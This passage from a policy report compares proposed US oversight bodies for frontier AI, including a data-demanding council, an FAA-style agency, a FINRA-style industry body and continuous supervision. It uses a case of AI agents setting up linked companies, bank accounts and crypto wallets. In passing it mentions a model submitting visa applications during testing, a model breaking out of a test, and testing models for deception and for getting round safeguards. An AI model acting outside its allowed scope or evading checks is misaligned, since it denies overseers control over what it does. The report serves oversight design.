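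The task force's first case was closer to this report's subject, because one company's software had turned up in the records of an agency with no role in testing AI. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders then warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other failings. One of the leaders, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

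On 3 December the six companies agreed to dates for the accord, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. As of 6 December these commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

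The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This would cover a model that breaks out of a test, but probably not the test company, whose agent opened its accounts at the owner's request.

The companies will also hire their own auditors, an arrangement that has led to capture before. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. The published commitments under the accord include nothing similar.

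### A council with power to demand data

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can already ask regulators for information, and its research office can subpoena financial companies. A stronger council would include the IRS, FinCEN and state registries. It could require these members, as well as banks, exchanges and cloud companies, to check their records against a list of suspicious companies. A small staff would study the matches, and the member agencies would decide what to do.

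If this council had one company's name, it could learn from the IRS that the same person was responsible for thirty companies. It could then ask the thirty banks about spending and the exchange about withdrawals to wallets. The switch to a foreign server in August wouldn't hide these records, because they don't depend on which model the agents use.

Judging the result would be harder for the council, since its members know finance and tax much better than AI. They would also be slow. In the Lawfare article *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) dismisses multiagency committees like the existing council as "cumbersome". Financial councils have noticed risks more often than they have acted on them, which partly supports this. But Thomas was looking for a body to approve AI rules quickly, and collecting records is a narrower job.

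AI companies would have little influence over the council, because they would neither pay for it nor vote in it. Its main drawback would be a loss of privacy.

### One lead agency

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This federal agency would have the power from its first day to block a model's release. Developers would have to supply information, which the agency's own engineers would judge. Because the same agency would then act, it would be clear who was responsible for a failure.

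*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out conditions that such an agency could meet. The government would set mandatory standards, evaluation would continue after release, and there would be a clear procedure for restricting a dangerous model. Officials would carry out the first independent checks themselves because no private market for such checks exists yet. ARI distrusts voluntary rules because, it says, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

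Thomas doubts that a new agency could work soon. It might take years to set up, and Congress doesn't let agencies pay civil servants the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers cost. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency will tend to follow the party in power.

The real FAA continues to oversee aircraft after approving them. Manufacturers must report certain failures, and the agency can order repairs or ground a fleet. An AI agency with similar duties might hear about the thirty companies and could order the developer to cut off their agents. But it would have no automatic right to see bank or tax records, and after August there would be no US developer to order. Government ownership also doesn't prevent capture. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on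 the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### An industry-funded body under a government supervisor

The most popular idea of the summer was an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that US brokerages must join and fund. It writes and enforces rules for them, which the SEC must approve and can change. Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

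Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the AI version on 14 July. Under his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers of the most advanced models would voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be released in the United States. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board, and industry would provide most of the money.

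Scores on regularly updated tests would determine which models count as advanced, and the rest would be exempt. That suits a body concerned with the strongest models, but the thirty companies could probably run on cheaper, exempt ones.

Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the idea had gained momentum, with praise from the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX. News broke days later that Bessent had helped develop a White House plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and Trump hadn't yet seen it. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

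The plan's status is uncertain. In October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body. The December dates concern separate auditors for each company, which is much less than Hassabis asked for.

Thomas, who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, gives the fullest design. Any developer with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to join, although the supervisor could later replace that threshold with a test of capability. Staff would audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and test models that developers use only internally. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then the supervisor and finally a federal court.

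The supervisor could require the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body failed to respond adequately. Thomas would build this supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests advanced models, because the SEC lacks the technical expertise.

Several features of the design are meant to prevent capture. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas would also give independent governors a majority of two or three. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both the independent and the industry governors. Companies that sell computing would fund the body through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its money. Google would presumably still have some influence, because it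 sells computing as well as developing models.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a balanced board may not be enough. They compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining "safe". Independent institutions would do the testing, and each company would have to commit funding and access to its models together, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw one or the other. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

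Keeping a body's funding separate from AI companies deals with capture more directly than counting votes does, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would provide the money.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that financial self-regulation didn't stay private. In the 1930s William Douglas, then head of the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. In 1975 Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers over the private regulators, partly because those regulators had left gaps. Courts have added further limits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

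If the government had little control over an AI body, letting that body block a company's product might be unconstitutional, but a lot of control would take away the speed that made it attractive. Cato would divide the work among several private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for hacking might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency and one for biology to the health department, while CAISI handled shared questions.

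This division is quite sensible for testing models, but it would recreate the original problem for the test company, because a company, a card and a wallet fall under neither hacking nor biology. CAISI would need an explicit duty to look for such combinations.

A single industry body would do better. Before August, it could require the developer to look for the linked agents. After the switch, US cloud companies would refuse to host unapproved models under Thomas's proposal, but the agents' new server is abroad. Neither version of the body would have a right to see the bank, tax or company records.

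### Continuous supervision of developers

Supervisors monitor banks and nuclear plants continuously, not just when a company introduces a new product. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US banking groups, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Such supervisors can demand almost any document, receive some reports daily or weekly, and get to know one company very well. They can do this without being based on site, as most British bank supervisors do.

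A similar team at an AI developer could read safety reports, question staff, inspect records of a model's reasoning and repeat a test that gave a surprising result. Peter Wills, who argued for this in a 2025 paper, would give supervisors the power to delay, change or undo a model's release.

One argument for continuous supervision is that a company can prepare for a standard inspection but not for questions it can't predict. Another is that some of the worst risks could appear between releases, when developers use new models for their own research. Continuous supervision is also affordable while there are few leading developers. A team of 15 to 20 at each of the accord's six signatories would take 90 to 120 people in total. Even at $1 million per person, that would cost about $90 million to $120 million a year, roughly ten times the US council's budget but very little compared with what these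 companies spend.

Capture is a serious problem for this arrangement because supervisors spend years with the same people, have wide discretion and work largely in secret. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made as a New York Fed examiner at Goldman Sachs. They seemed to show her colleagues hesitating to challenge the bank, though the New York Fed rejected her account. Supervisory agencies can reduce the risk by assigning staff to a different company at least every five years and making them wait before they take a job in the industry.

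They can also examine several companies on the same question at once. Bank supervisors did more of this after 2008, because they had missed the links between banks by studying them one at a time. Teams at AI developers could make the same mistake if the test company's owner used models from different developers for different steps.

### The results

| Arrangement | Reach | Data | Skill | Action | Borders | Cost and capture |
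|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present division, with the accord | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Cheap; high risk of capture |
| Council with power to demand data | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Moderate cost; low risk |
| Lead agency | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Expensive; medium risk |
| Industry-funded body | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Industry pays; high risk |
| Continuous supervision | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Expensive; high risk |

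These ratings are rough judgements, and they assume that each body gets the powers its supporters want. Several were close.

Reach was hardest to judge for the three bodies that focus on developers. The developer's logs might cover every part of the scheme until August but nothing after the switch, so the rating of "fair" is a compromise between excellent and useless. The council gets "good" because it would still have its records in September, although it would miss a wallet that had never dealt with an exchange.

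The present system gets "fair" for action because a bank can freeze an account and a developer can cut off a customer within minutes, without a new law, if they have a reason to. An industry-funded body might have that reason, but after *Alpine* it would probably need a government agency to approve its most serious penalties.

FinCEN can already ask its counterparts in other countries about suspicious payments, which helps the present system and the council equally. A lead agency or an industry body could make rules for US companies that host foreign models. Supervisors inside American developers could do neither.

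The council and the lead agency are the hardest to choose between overall. The council would be better at finding the thirty companies, but the agency would be better at understanding and stopping them. If Congress let the agency search other agencies' records, it would probably be the best option in the table. But the privacy risks of joining so many records are a good reason to let the agency see only the matches.

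### Testing models and watching their use

Under most of these proposals, a body would examine a model before its release, but an assembled capability appears later, when people use the model. Suppose the test company's model had passed a 30-day review in February. In March the owner formed the first company, and an EIN, a bank account and a wallet followed. The model hadn't changed, so a second review in July would probably have produced the same result, unless the testers happened to give the model a similar set of companies and accounts.

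Some of the proposals would continue oversight after a model's release. Hassabis would have developers work with the new body on serious weaknesses discovered later, and ARI wants evaluation to continue. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's system for continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. Thomas's auditors would check how developers monitor released models. But these plans focus on the model or its developer, and none would have a developer look for customers' agents that collect companies and wallets.

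FINRA spends much of its time monitoring what traders do. Its computers search records of trading across US markets for signs of manipulation, so a body that copied this daily work would pay far more attention to what AI agents do than one that copied only FINRA's structure. Bernard Madoff's case shows the limits of this approach. His brokerage was a FINRA member, but he ran his fraud through an investment-advice business over which FINRA had no authority.

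All five arrangements could cover agents in use, with different amounts of legal change.

| Arrangement | Possible extension | Legal change |
|---|---|---|
| Present division, with the accord | Add checks on customers' agents to the minimum standards due on 31 January | None, while it stays voluntary |
| Council | Match lists of suspicious companies across agencies | An exception to tax secrecy; subpoenas for cloud and AI companies; a purpose wider than financial stability |
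| Lead agency | Collect reports from developers and agent platforms, and send names to other agencies to check | A new law, including the same tax exception |
| Industry-funded body | Require members to look for linked agents and warn the supervisor | A new law that puts this within the body's scope; an antitrust exemption |
| Continuous supervision | Test how well each developer looks for linked agents, and compare developers | A law giving supervisors access to customers' logs, with limits |

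The industry body needs an antitrust exemption because its members are competitors. In September, according to Linford's newsletter *AI's pacing pact meets its first antitrust test* (2026), four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Warning a rival about a dangerous customer is very different from agreeing to slow down, but company lawyers might well want protection for both. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version of the body, with such protection, before Congress acts.

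Developers may also need legal protection when they report customers. Banks have this protection under the Bank Secrecy Act, but AI companies don't, and the 1986 Stored Communications Act may limit what they can voluntarily share with officials outside an emergency. Supervisors could use anonymous logs to better protect privacy, but they would then need a further step to reveal the name before anyone could match a suspicious agent to a bank account.

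Thomas's body would probably be the easiest of the new ones to extend, since its staff would already be auditing how developers monitor released models. The choice of supervisor could affect its access to information from bank reports. The Bank Secrecy Act allows FinCEN to share its reports with self-regulatory bodies registered with the SEC, such as FINRA. If Congress gave an AI body the same status, as the Bessent plan might have done, its staff could ask whether banks had reported the companies behind a group of agents. Thomas prefers CAISI as the supervisor because of its technical skill, but a body under CAISI would need its own right to ask for this information.

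Michael's reporting system would be the quickest to extend because the task force is still designing it. Officials could add hidden links between one customer's companies to the list of things developers report. The test company's developer would have had until August to notice those links.
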